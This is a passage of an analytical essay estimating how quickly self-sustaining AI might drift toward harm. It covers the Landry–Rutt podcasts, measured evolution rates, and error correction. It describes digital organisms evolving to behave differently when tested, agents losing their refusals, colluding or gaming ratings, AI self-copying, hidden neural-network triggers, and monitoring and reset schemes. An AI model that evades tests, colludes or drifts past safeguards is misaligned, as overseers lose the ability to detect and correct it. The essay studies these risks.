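Landry gave several timescales in two podcast interviews with Jim Rutt in March 2023. In the first, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he said the process would take "maybe two or three generations of people", which is 50 to 75 years. He said that people, like a frog in slowly heating water, would not notice that they were giving up power to machines that could eventually manufacture themselves.

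This estimate covers a different stage from Ellen's. Landry was describing how companies and armies, each for its own gain, automate one task after another until no important job needs a human. Selection inside a self-sustaining system could begin only near the end of that process. Two or three generations may be a reasonable guess for automating an economy, but it doesn't include the time the machines would then take to make the Earth unliveable.

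Rutt supposed, as an example, that 10,000 early general-purpose AIs exist in 2050 and that a few of them tend to expand but most do not. He asked whether the expanding ones would completely dominate by 2100, and Landry answered "Of course."

Unlike the other estimates, this one includes a starting population, a start date and an end date, so we can use the growth equation to calculate the advantage it requires. If "a few" means five and "dominate" means 99%, the expanding AIs must gain on the rest by about 24% a year for fifty years. That is almost nine times the yearly advantage that Ellen's 500 years would require. Such an advantage is plausible for competing products, some of which have displaced their rivals within a decade. However, Rutt assumed from the start that some AIs grow and others don't, while Landry argues that this difference will arise by itself. Rutt's example also has nobody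 trying to stop the expanding AIs.

Rutt then suggested agreeing not to let AIs modify themselves or grow without human direction. Landry replied that this would work for a while, with people acting as a barrier between the machines and their own improvement, but that the barrier would leak. Whenever people sealed one leak, another would appear, and each would make the machines slightly better at persisting. He called this a ratchet, a mechanism that moves only one way, but it would not be one if people could undo the gains as well as seal the leaks. To estimate a timescale from this, he would need to know how often leaks occur, how much each one adds, and how much people can undo afterwards.

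Landry ended that part of the interview by asking whether the risk over "the next millennia" could be less than 99.99%. A steady chance of about 0.9% a year would produce that risk over a thousand years and make the disaster more likely than not within 75 years. Landry gave no yearly figure, and his 99.99% covers both substrate-needs convergence and the better-known danger that an AI seizes resources to pursue its goals.

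Seventeen days later, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry gave longer periods. He said the environmental harm might not appear within a few years or even a few decades, but would appear over hundreds of years. Later he mentioned a hundred years or so, and then said there was a very high probability that pollution would disable all cellular life within a thousand years. These statements are consistent if the harm becomes visible after a century and total after ten centuries, but Landry did not explain them that way.

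Rutt thought it would take far more than a hundred years for chip factories and data centres to cover a significant share of the Earth. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into less than a hundred square miles and all its data centres into perhaps a thousand. On those figures, they occupy about 0.002% of the land. Reaching 10% would take a 5,200-fold expansion, which is about 290 years of growth at 3% but only about 60 years if the area doubles every five years. Rutt's intuition therefore holds only if the economy grows at familiar rates rather than building itself much faster.

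Landry himself answered that the damage spreads beyond the factory. He pointed to the last 200 years, in which people have covered or converted a large part of the land surface and spread plastics, lead and radioactive material well beyond it. Rutt objected that most of this destruction came from farming, a comparatively low-tech activity, and Landry replied that demand from cities drives the farming. The history shows that an expanding population can transform a planet in a few centuries without intending to. But human demand drove that change, and Landry would need to know how fast machines would come to generate demand of their own, which is unknown.

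He also made a more extreme version of Ellen's waste-heat argument. He said that if energy use keeps growing as it has for a thousand years, the Earth's surface will be hotter than the Sun's in well under 400 years. The Sun's surface is about 5,770 kelvin, and heating the Earth's surface to that temperature would take about 8,500 times as much power as heating it enough to melt lead. At 2.3% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in about 930 years. To reach it in 400, energy use would have to grow by more than 5% a year.

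Rutt replied that exponential growth eventually stops, quoting the economist Herb Stein's remark that something that cannot go on forever will not. He proposed capping energy use at 4,000 watts per person, roughly the level in Portugal. For today's eight billion people, that comes to 32 trillion watts, about 0.03% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Rutt also estimated that humanity's burden on the environment has grown about 130-fold since 1700, because both population and energy use per person have risen. That is about 1.5% a year, half the rate that Ellen's date requires. Landry agreed that a cap would help but said it depends on people choosing it collectively. According to his theory, they could do so only while they still controlled the machines.

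In the same interview, Landry claimed that in the general case nobody can assert that an AI will be even 10% aligned with human interests over even ten minutes. He based this on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which states that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But the theorem concerns a method that must work for all programs and for unlimited running time. For one program, with known inputs and a limit of ten minutes, an engineer can run an isolated copy and observe what it does. Rutt made a related proposal, to send a model a million test inputs and study the results.

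Landry replied that such tests become unreliable once a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when people publish a chatbot's answers and its developers train the next version on them. This does limit testing, but it does not show how soon a failure that the tests missed would come, and unpredictability alone cannot support a forecast of disaster within a thousand years. For that, Landry relies on selection to push the unpredictable changes in one direction, so the forecast depends on how strong that selection is.

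### Estimates at the other extreme

The commenter who asked Ellen about speed agreed that a very large system, given a very long time, would end up full of AIs that serve only their own propagation. But the commenter expected selection on the machines to be so weak, and superintelligent AIs to be so good at minimising errors, that the effect might not be measurable in the solar system before the Sun explodes.

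As a claim about a variant's advantage, this would be extraordinary, because a variant that started at one in a million could stay below 1% of the population for 5 billion years only if its advantage were less than two billionths a year. The commenter's position makes more sense if the AI removes harmful variants faster than they multiply, which would make their net advantage negative. The commenter and Ellen could therefore differ over whether one quantity, the net advantage after correction, is above or below zero, rather than over millions of small quantities.

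The same commenter did not think humans could resist selection. Without technology more powerful than today's, they expected "bizarre cultures" that value reproduction above all else to control human society within a few thousand generations (three thousand generations is about 75,000 years), even if people now would not want that. The commenter acknowledged that the contrast between humans and machines depended heavily on the AI's skill at modelling outcomes.

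Ellen agreed about the human cultures, unless people manage to unite around their shared biological needs. About the machines, he asked whether an intuition was good enough when everyone's life was at stake, and what "error" would mean in a system that keeps rewriting itself. An engineer can fix a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but there is no stored copy of what a constantly learning economy of machines ought to be doing. This is a fair challenge to the claim that correction would work, but it doesn't show how long the drift would take, and the estimate of "at most hundreds of years" also needs more than intuition to support it.

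A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that the proofs rely on infinite time, and thought it more relevant to ask whether control would be lost before the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. The commenter argued that this would happen on a timescale that matters only if the superintelligence were incompetent, spending too little of its processing on watching for the drift and correcting it.

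Petillo answered that the AI would be incompetent only in the sense that it could not keep the consequences of its actions in line with its original values. According to the theory, no system could do this, however well it used its resources. He also denied that the arguments assume infinite time or "timescales so long as to not matter".

His reply corrects the commenter's reading of the theory but does not give the missing timescale. A task that nobody can keep up forever can still be kept up for a very long time, as with buildings that have stood for thousands of years. To rule out a similarly long delay, the theory would need a minimum rate at which uncorrected effects accumulate, and Petillo's post does not give one.

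A risk of losing control in every century does not make loss of control certain, even over infinite time. It would become certain if the chance stayed above some fixed minimum every century. But suppose the chance is 1% in the first century and halves in each century after that, because the system keeps improving its safeguards. The total chance over all future time is then just under 2%. It is doubtful that a real system could improve so steadily.

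The table lists each estimate with the quantity that its holder would need to supply.

| Estimate | Holder | Basis | Missing quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three human generations | Landry | People gradually hand work over to machines | Time from the handover to lethal harm |
| Expanding AIs go from a few in 2050 to dominance by 2100 | Rutt's example, accepted by Landry | Systems that expand outnumber those that do not | Their actual growth advantage, and the effect of attempts to stop them |
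| Harm over a hundred to several hundred years; very probably lethal to all cells within a thousand | Landry | Past spread of industry and pollution | Growth rate of demand from the machines themselves |
| At most hundreds of years | Ellen | 3.4 billion years of evolution, shortened by four factors | Size of each factor, and the net advantage of harmful variants |
| Under 400 years, or within 50 generations | Ellen | Waste heat from growing energy use | Any link between selection and energy growth |
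| Well before 400 years | Landry | The same trend, up to the temperature of the Sun's surface | The same link, and a reason to expect growth above 5% a year |
| Soon enough to matter | Petillo, summarising the theory | Sufficient control is impossible for any system | Minimum rate at which uncorrected effects accumulate |
| No measurable effect before the Sun dies | Commenter on Ellen's post | Weak selection and very good error correction | Strength of selection, and the share of harmful variants the AI would catch |
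| Perhaps only in infinite time | Commenter on Petillo's post | A competent AI would monitor and correct itself | Chance of failure per century, and whether it falls over time |

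## Measured rates of evolution in organisms, software and AI agents

The closest evidence on how fast selection would change a self-sustaining AI comes from bacteria, small self-copying computer programs, and AI agents that learn from their own experience. Change is often fast at first, but the longest records, which come from biology, show it slowing.

### Fast starts in bacteria

Richard Lenski began his long-term evolution experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one strain. According to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh growth medium every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings, so they go through about 2,400 generations a year. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can later thaw the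 ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. They measure fitness as the number of times the descendants double while the ancestors double once.

Fitness rose from 1 to about 1.3 in the first 2,000 generations, which took ten months. After 50,000 generations, or about 20 years, it had reached only about 1.7. If it had kept rising by 30% every 2,000 generations, it would have reached about 700.

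*What is adaptation by natural selection?* gives two reasons for the slowdown. One is competition between lineages with different good mutations. The other is that a given mutation helps a well-adapted bacterium less than a poorly adapted one.

The gains have slowed without stopping. As *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts, Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the 50,000 generations. One levels off at a maximum. The other is a power law with no maximum:

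fitness = (1 + bt)^a

Here t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The power law fits better, and it predicts later fitness accurately even when fitted only to the early part of the record. The value of a is close to 0.1, so in the long run, multiplying the number of generations by ten raises fitness by only about a quarter.

These results support Landry and Ellen on one point, since the bacteria kept improving through selection for 50,000 generations in an environment that hardly changed. But the early pace predicted the later pace very poorly. The experiment also doesn't measure how fast a population would expand or lose a safeguard, because the daily transfer limits the bacteria's numbers and the flask contains no mechanism for keeping them unchanged.

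Antibiotic resistance can look much faster if it evolved before the drug was introduced, as methicillin resistance appears to have done. British doctors began using methicillin in 1959 against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections that had already become resistant to penicillin. Laboratories found the first methicillin-resistant strains within about a year, and for decades the resistance seemed to have evolved within months. In 2017, Harkins and colleagues sequenced the genomes of some of the earliest stored samples and estimated that the bacteria had acquired the resistance gene in the mid-1940s, about 14 years before any patient received methicillin. The wide use of penicillin had probably favoured bacteria with the gene.

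Methicillin therefore made an existing variant more common, which takes far less time than for a new one to arise. The same would apply to the dangerous abilities that Ellen expects an AI to inherit from people. The case also shows how easily an observer can date the start of an evolutionary change too late.

### Why short studies give high rates

In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared published rates of evolution and found that they depend on how long the observer watches. *Fluctuating selection* gives the relationship as

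R = a × t^z, with z close to −1

where R is the measured rate, t is the time between the two measurements and a is a constant. It holds for intervals of up to ten million generations. If z is exactly −1, doubling the interval halves the rate, so the total change is the same however long the interval. A lineage watched for 100,000 generations has then moved no further from its starting point, on average, than one watched for 100. Anyone who multiplied the short-term rate by 1,000 to predict the longer change would get an answer 1,000 times too large.

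*A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* provides typical short-term rates. It compares an invasive plant's 1994 and 2005 populations, and the traits that changed significantly did so by 0.011 to 0.126 standard deviations per generation. A standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, and for human height it is about 7 centimetres. A rate of 0.06 would therefore make people 4 millimetres taller each generation, which is an unremarkable change. Over 10,000 generations it would make them 42 metres taller, so such a rate could not continue for that long.

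Real populations do not keep evolving at a constant rate. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* notes that a long interval averages over fast periods, slow periods and reversals. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?*, a review of how fishing changes the size and breeding age of fish, reports that selection also uses up the variation it works on. Most of the experiments it covers ran for only a few generations and found much faster change than observations of wild fish did. Computer models of the same process usually hold the variation constant, so their rates barely slow over a century. Testing the published timescales involves a similar simplification, because it requires using a fixed advantage in the growth equation.

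*Fluctuating selection* suggests another cause. Over long periods, selection mostly keeps a species near the form that suits its surroundings, and that form changes very slowly. A bird species' beaks may get larger over a few dry years and smaller again when the rain returns.

Some of the pattern may be arithmetic. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* warns that plotting rates against time can produce a downward slope by itself, because a rate has time in its denominator. For example, a one-millimetre error in comparing two bones looks like rapid evolution when divided by ten years but is negligible when divided by a million. Geneticists find the same decline in the DNA of viruses, bacteria, insects and primates, and *Time dependency of foamy virus evolutionary rate estimates* describes its causes as still very unclear. But a short-term rate is a poor basis for a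 long-term forecast whether the cause is biological or statistical.

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 rates of change in human culture, including technology, with 503 in animals and finds that the cultural rates also fall as the measurement interval grows. Culture still changes faster than biology after a correction for this, which gives some support to people who expect machines to outpace animals. But the findings don't support the assumption that a burst of change in one decade will continue for centuries.

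This evidence does not show that a self-sustaining AI would settle down. Species stay near a form that suits them, but Ellen expects machines to start far from their ideal conditions. Even a small total change could be enough to kill people. For example, if the control code for every refinery stopped cleaning the exhaust, the harm would be much the same even if the code hardly changed afterwards.

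### Programs that copy themselves

Digital evolution experiments can run for thousands of generations without taking years. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues published one that used Avida, a virtual world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. They ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs for about 16,000 generations each. Programs that performed any of nine logical operations on numbers got extra processor time, which let them make more copies of themselves.

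The hardest operation, which checks bit by bit whether two numbers match, evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50. Selection could therefore build a mechanism with many interdependent parts, a task Yudkowsky considered its great weakness, but only when the intermediate steps were rewarded too.

The experimenters had to write the first program, which could already copy itself, and supply the virtual processor and the list of rewards. They also set an error rate of one in 400 for each instruction copied, about 250,000 times the error rate per DNA base in large organisms. No program in Avida had to make or repair the computer it ran on. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* notes that work with Avida and its predecessor Tierra typically starts from hand-written programs that copy themselves, and that many evolution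 experiments build copying and mutation into the software as a shortcut.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes another Avida run that had a safeguard. Ofria wanted a population in which no program copied itself faster than its ancestors. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the run, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster.

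Copying speeds rose anyway, because some programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the real ones, but programs evolved to speed up only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed. He finally stopped the increase by tracking speeds in the live population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

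This is an anecdote without a published rate, but it is closely relevant to Petillo's chain. The programs twice evolved ways past a safeguard, without any planning, before a better safeguard held. Ofria could pause time and inspect every member of the population, which the controller of a world-spanning industry would be unable to do.

### AI agents that learn on the job

Three papers from late 2025 measured how current AI systems change under feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that rewrite their own memory, tools, weights or working procedure. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a running record of which actions had been rewarded. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on the messages a simulated audience preferred. The table gives the main results. Where a paper tested several models on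 the same measure, the row shows the largest change.

| Study | What changed | Length | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Agent's written memory | 3 rounds | Refusing to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Agent's working procedure | 20 iterations | Refusing to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Han and colleagues | Record of past results | 5 rounds | Using a coding tool on hard problems | 57.3% | 17.2% |
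| El and Zou | Model weights | One pass of training | Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| El and Zou | Model weights | One pass of training | Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems, with nothing harmful among them, and wrote down strategies for later use. After three rounds, it refused only about half of the malicious requests it had almost always refused before, although its weights had not changed. The share of malicious requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself. This raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, reversing a little over a quarter of the drop.

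This change in behavior came from one agent reading its own notes, not from training or biological selection. Deleting the notes should undo the change, but an agent that depended on them would also lose whatever else it had learned.

A customer-service agent in the same paper changed more abruptly. Over 100 simulated conversations, its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Measurements over the first 50 rounds would have shown almost no change, so a slow start can mislead as badly as a fast one. However, this was one simulated run with only ten test questions at each check.

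Han and colleagues studied something milder than harmful code. Their agents solved mathematics problems either directly, which deducted 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. Using the tool on easy problems wastes points. A correct answer on a hard problem earns 5 points, so using the tool there raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The researchers showed each agent up to five easy problems and then tested it on hard ones.

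The steepest fall came in a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained with a bonus for using the tool. Its tool use fell by 15.9 points after one easy problem, then by 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1 points in later rounds as they added more. If it had kept falling at the initial rate, it would have reached zero by the fourth round, but it was still 22.3%. Accuracy on hard problems also fell, from 59.2% to 45.2%. The weights again stayed the same, and the agent was learning the wrong lesson from a handful of examples.

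Capability often levels off in the same way. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, describes rapid saturation in most loops where a model tries to improve itself without help.

Han and colleagues also tested whether bad behaviour spreads between agents. Eight agents chose, over three rounds, whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, colluders lost 20%, while those who stayed out kept what they had. When success required two or four colluders, collusion rose despite earlier training against it. In one run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight. When success required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

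The same agents with the same training drifted in opposite directions depending on one number in the payoff rule. In a separate bargaining game, trained agents rarely broke their assigned roles in any of the six rounds, while untrained agents broke theirs increasingly often. The direction of drift depends on which behaviour is rewarded, so these results count against the idea that learning agents always drift away from their training.

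The experiment on working procedures clearly involved selection. Software generated different versions of an agent's procedure over 20 iterations, and Shao and colleagues kept the version that scored best on a coding test. That version had the agent write three solutions and combine them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request is often the most harmful one. Harm was therefore a side effect of the selected procedure, though nobody had rewarded it, much as Petillo's third and fourth steps describe. However, the agent was unreliable from the start, and the people who chose the test could have included safety in the score.

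El and Zou combined selection with training. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. Undesirable behaviour increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of choices, so the simulated audience's choices partly reflected real preferences.

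The 57% increase in misrepresentation is relative, and amounts to only about one extra misleading pitch in 190. It also occurred in a model whose sales barely improved, so success with customers may not explain it. Training the same model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase comes from the training itself. In the exception, a version of Meta's Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

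Ordinary self-training can weaken safeguards too. Shao and colleagues let two models write and solve their own coding problems for 200 training steps and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained no openly harmful material. Brief safety training afterwards raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

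### Evolution without a breeder

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The procedure search and the simulated audience were both breeder settings, but Landry and Ellen's argument depends on an ecosystem setting.

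The three expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, for much the same reasons as Ellen. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, cites the inheritance of learned traits and improvement by design. These are good reasons to expect rapid evolution, but they don't establish a rate. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming". According to Qubit's *Szathmáry Eörs* (2026), the three also argue that limits on self-copying may favour systems that can evade those limits, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Ofria's programs did something similar on a small scale.

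The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close such evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that people should speculate about the timescale with "restrained confidence", because AI companies disclose too little and feedback could suddenly speed things up. They point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, but concede that this ability did not evolve. They add that even breeders can miss rare, catastrophic failures, since they can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests.

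There is also no agreed way to tell when a system has started to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a reproducible method for deciding when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls. Without one, two research groups could watch the same agents and disagree about whether there was any evolution to measure.

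No published experiment appears to test a system that reproduces its own hardware over many generations while something corrects its errors. The agents in the 2025 papers went through one to 200 rounds of change on computers that people built and maintained, and none had to make a working successor. The researchers mostly let changes accumulate and tested remedies separately, but the operator of a real system could erase a bad memory after the first round.

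Researchers could test the software half of this now, but testing the hardware half would require a factory that builds factories. For the software test, they could let thousands of agents copy and modify one another while a safeguard runs, and track the share of agents that carry a known harmful variant. How fast that share rose or fell would give the variant's net advantage, which is missing from both Ellen's estimate and his critics'.

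## How error correction changes the timescale

A harmful variant spreads through a self-sustaining AI only if the system copies it faster than it removes it. Error correction removes such variants by detecting departures from a reference or aim and reversing them. Depending on how well it works, error correction could stop selection-driven drift, slow it down or make no difference. Ellen expects it to fail within centuries, while his most confident critic expects it to hold until the Sun dies.

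### How much removal is enough

Suppose that in every generation the system's safeguards find and replace a fraction c of the parts that carry a variant. This removal rate counts directly against the variant's advantage s, so the growth equation becomes

dp/dt = (s − c)p(1 − p)

where p is still the variant's share of the population. The table applies the equation to the earlier example, a variant with a 3% advantage that starts at one in a million and reaches one half in 460 generations if nothing removes it.

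| Removal rate c | Net advantage s − c | Generations to reach one half | With weekly copying | With a five-year hardware cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 460 | 9 years | 2,300 years |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 690 | 13 years | 3,500 years |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 26 years | 6,900 years |
| 0.029 | 0.001 | 14,000 | 260 years | 69,000 years |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | Never: the variant dies out | – | – |

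If c is larger than s, the variant declines. At a removal rate of 5%, a variant with 1,000 copies would be down to one copy after about 350 generations. If c is smaller than s, the variant still takes over, usually not much later. The takeover would be a thousand times slower only if c were 99.9% of s, and nobody could count on such a close match. A safeguard will therefore usually either eliminate a given variant or delay its takeover by a modest factor.

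Error correction can stop a variant from spreading without finding every copy. The removal rate, c, is the fraction of parts inspected per generation multiplied by the chance that an inspection recognises the variant. If inspectors always recognise it, checking 5% of the parts each generation is enough to overcome a 3% advantage. In a population of a billion parts with 1,000 carriers, this would find about 50 carriers in the first generation, and the system could then search for the variant everywhere. If inspectors recognise only one carrier in ten, checking 5% of the parts gives c = 0.005, and the variant takes over in about 550 generations. If they never recognise it, c is zero however many parts they check.

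### Copying too exact for selection

The simplest way to prevent drift would be to leave selection nothing to work on. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that things can copy themselves and compete for limited resources without evolving to any important degree. He starts from Price's equation, a general formula for the effect of selection:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

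Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Here it is large only if the members of a population differ a good deal both in some characteristic and in how many copies they leave, and the two differences go together. Complex adaptations also require this to continue over many generations, with offspring that reliably keep their parents' characteristics. Companies compete and go bankrupt, but Yudkowsky thinks a spin-off resembles its parent too loosely for advantages to accumulate.

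His nanodevices, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves, would fail for the opposite reason. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting their building instructions so that a single flipped bit would scramble the whole text. A copying error would then produce a useless device instead of a slightly different one. Each device also passes on the original instructions, so a mistake in its own assembly would normally not be inherited. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recommends similar measures for molecular factories, including strict copying fidelity and a single line of descent that produces the same design every time, with no mixing of parents.

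Yudkowsky allows for one way an error could get past error correction. A robot arm that fails to grab a certain carbon atom might build another arm with the same fault, so the fault would be passed on even though the instructions never changed. He calls such an error a prion, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and supposes that it shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of about one part in 100 million. By the growth equation, a fault that began in one in a million of the population would need more than a billion generations to reach half of it, or more than 40,000 years of uninterrupted copying.

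He expected the devices to run out of atoms long before that. If each weighed a trillionth of a gram, about 130 doublings would turn the whole Earth into devices. After that, selection could continue only if devices died and freed up material, and he thought diamond devices might not complete another generation before the Sun died.

Unlike these devices, a self-sustaining AI would keep replacing worn parts for as long as it ran, and its learning would create new variants even if its copying were perfect. Exact copying protects only against cosmic rays and other sources of random damage.

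A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that evolution can do harm without building anything complex. If a separate circuit stops self-copying machines from copying indefinitely, one mutation that disables it is enough to start unlimited growth. Another commenter doubted that anyone would keep the encryption, because a machine that must constantly decrypt its instructions and cannot adapt to changing conditions would lose to rivals without those limitations. That objection matters less for a system that has no rivals.

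### What redundancy can do

Near-perfect copying does not need perfect hardware. Suppose that a system stores five copies of every bit, that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and that each check restores the majority value. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies flip. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about

10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

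or one in 100 million billion. A large archive still needs a few more copies than that. The table shows how often a wrong bit would get through in a store of 10¹⁵ bits, about 125 terabytes, that the system checks once a day.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, per bit | Wrong bits in the whole store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | A billion a day |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3,000 a day |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | One every 100 days |
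| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | One every 78,000 years |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | One every 22 billion years |

Going from five copies to nine less than doubles the storage but extends the wait from months to longer than the age of the universe. More efficient codes achieve similar reliability with less storage. Calculations can be protected in the same way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a billion operations to a billion billion only doubles the redundancy required.

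All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. If a single event could corrupt most copies at once, and had a one in a billion chance of happening per check, the failure rate would be at least one in a billion. That is 100 million times the figure for five copies, and adding more copies in the same place would not lower it. Storing the copies on different continents protects against earthquakes and fires, but not against a flaw that every copy shares, such as a security hole in the software that runs them all.

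### Preserving goals for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use this arithmetic in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) to argue that AI could make an institution stable for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution staffed entirely by such AI could automate everything its survival depends on, including energy and manufacturing, so it would be a self-sustaining AI.

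The institution would store its values as whole minds, either emulated human brains or AI systems that had learned its founders' wishes in detail. Written rules leave gaps when the world changes, but a stored mind can give an opinion on a situation the founders never imagined. Error correction would keep the minds identical to the originals, and storing copies around the world would ensure that some survived any local disaster.

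Error correction guarantees that a program is stored and runs correctly, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the program can still learn something that changes its goals. They note that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values were too, new experience might occasionally shift them. As a remedy, they propose limiting how much experience any powerful system accumulates.

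For a difficult decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of an original mind and tell it only what it needs to know. Because the briefing might sway its judgement, the institution would brief several copies in different ways and have them compare conclusions. It would often reset systems doing routine work to a well-tested earlier state. Systems that need long experience, such as researchers, would work under supervisors that had learned less and could veto anything dangerous. Other systems would test them in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal computations. If an argument or discovery kept corrupting whoever studied it, the institution could forbid the subject or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether.

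They also think something like a computer virus could probably evolve inside such an institution in favourable conditions. But they think error correction would eliminate copying errors as a source of variation, while resets and supervision would limit other sources and catch bugs that had begun to spread.

They allow three exceptions. A more powerful alien civilisation could overthrow the institution, usable energy and matter will eventually run out, and some event might disrupt the entire universe. They are also less sure that goals would stay stable than that information could be stored, and say they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long while standing still. For a trillion years, setting aliens aside, they think stability is more likely than not to be feasible.

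These claims are about what a determined institution could do, and they depend on large assumptions. People must already know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and the institution must have no serious military or economic rival. The three authors say that their main uncertainty about outside attack is cybersecurity, because one hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system. Redundancy cannot remove this weakness, because the whole system shares it.

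### Errors with no reference copy

Ellen objects that most harmful behaviour, unlike a flipped bit, cannot be checked against a stored copy.

A program that never changes can still produce harmful output. A filter could block a list of dangerous words, but "kill" may appear in a film title, a report that senators killed a bill, or a threat, so filtering correctly would require interpreting the context. If the program learned from data, the fault may also be hidden. Someone who tampers with a neural network can make it behave normally until it receives a particular input, and finding that input may be computationally infeasible even for an inspector who can see every weight. In a self-sustaining AI, the harm could come from the combined effects of mines, refineries, power stations and data centres, all running code that keeps changing. Restoring an earlier version of the code might not help,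 because it suited conditions that have since changed.

He adds that monitoring cannot keep up, because tracking the effects of one piece of code takes several others, which have effects of their own. Checking also takes time, and a small effect may grow or spread too far to correct before the check is done.

These are good reasons to doubt that any system could correct every unwanted effect of its actions. But substrate-needs convergence requires a more specific failure, in which the system misses the effects that make the Earth unliveable. Those effects can be measured against a fixed reference, because people need much the same air, water and temperatures from one century to the next. Ellen himself defines safety as keeping conditions within the range humans can survive. A machine could check conditions against that range with thermometers and air samples, without first working out what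 all its code does. It would still have to trace a dangerous change to its cause and stop it in time, perhaps while much of its industry depended on that cause. It might have decades to do this if the change were gradual warming, but might have no time after a sudden release of poison.

The result about hidden triggers also concerns an attacker who designs the trigger. Under selection, a variant that hides would have to arise by chance. This happened with Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to stop copying themselves when tested, but he built a better check.

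### Selection for what escapes

The last step of Ellen's argument, that selection favours whatever the safeguards fail to detect, matters most for the timescale. In the equation, c may be well above s for almost every variant but zero for the few that the safeguards miss.

If error correction catches most variants, the wait for one that escapes may be much longer than the time it takes to spread. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 growth-favouring variants a year, each with an advantage of 3%, and that one in a million escapes notice. By Haldane's rule, about 6% of the variants that escape would survive their first few generations, so one would establish itself about every 17,000 years. If one in a thousand escaped notice, one would establish itself about every 17 years. Both escape rates are invented, but they show how the quality of the safeguards can move an estimate from decades to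 many millennia without changing how fast a variant spreads.

Resets weaken Ellen's point because they work even if nobody notices a variant. If the system wipes its software every 100 generations and reinstalls a clean copy, a variant with a 3% advantage can multiply only about twentyfold before it is erased. If it started at one in a million, it would never exceed 0.002% of the population. To keep spreading, a variant would have to survive the reset by altering the clean copy, the machinery that installs it, or some part of the system that resets do not reach.

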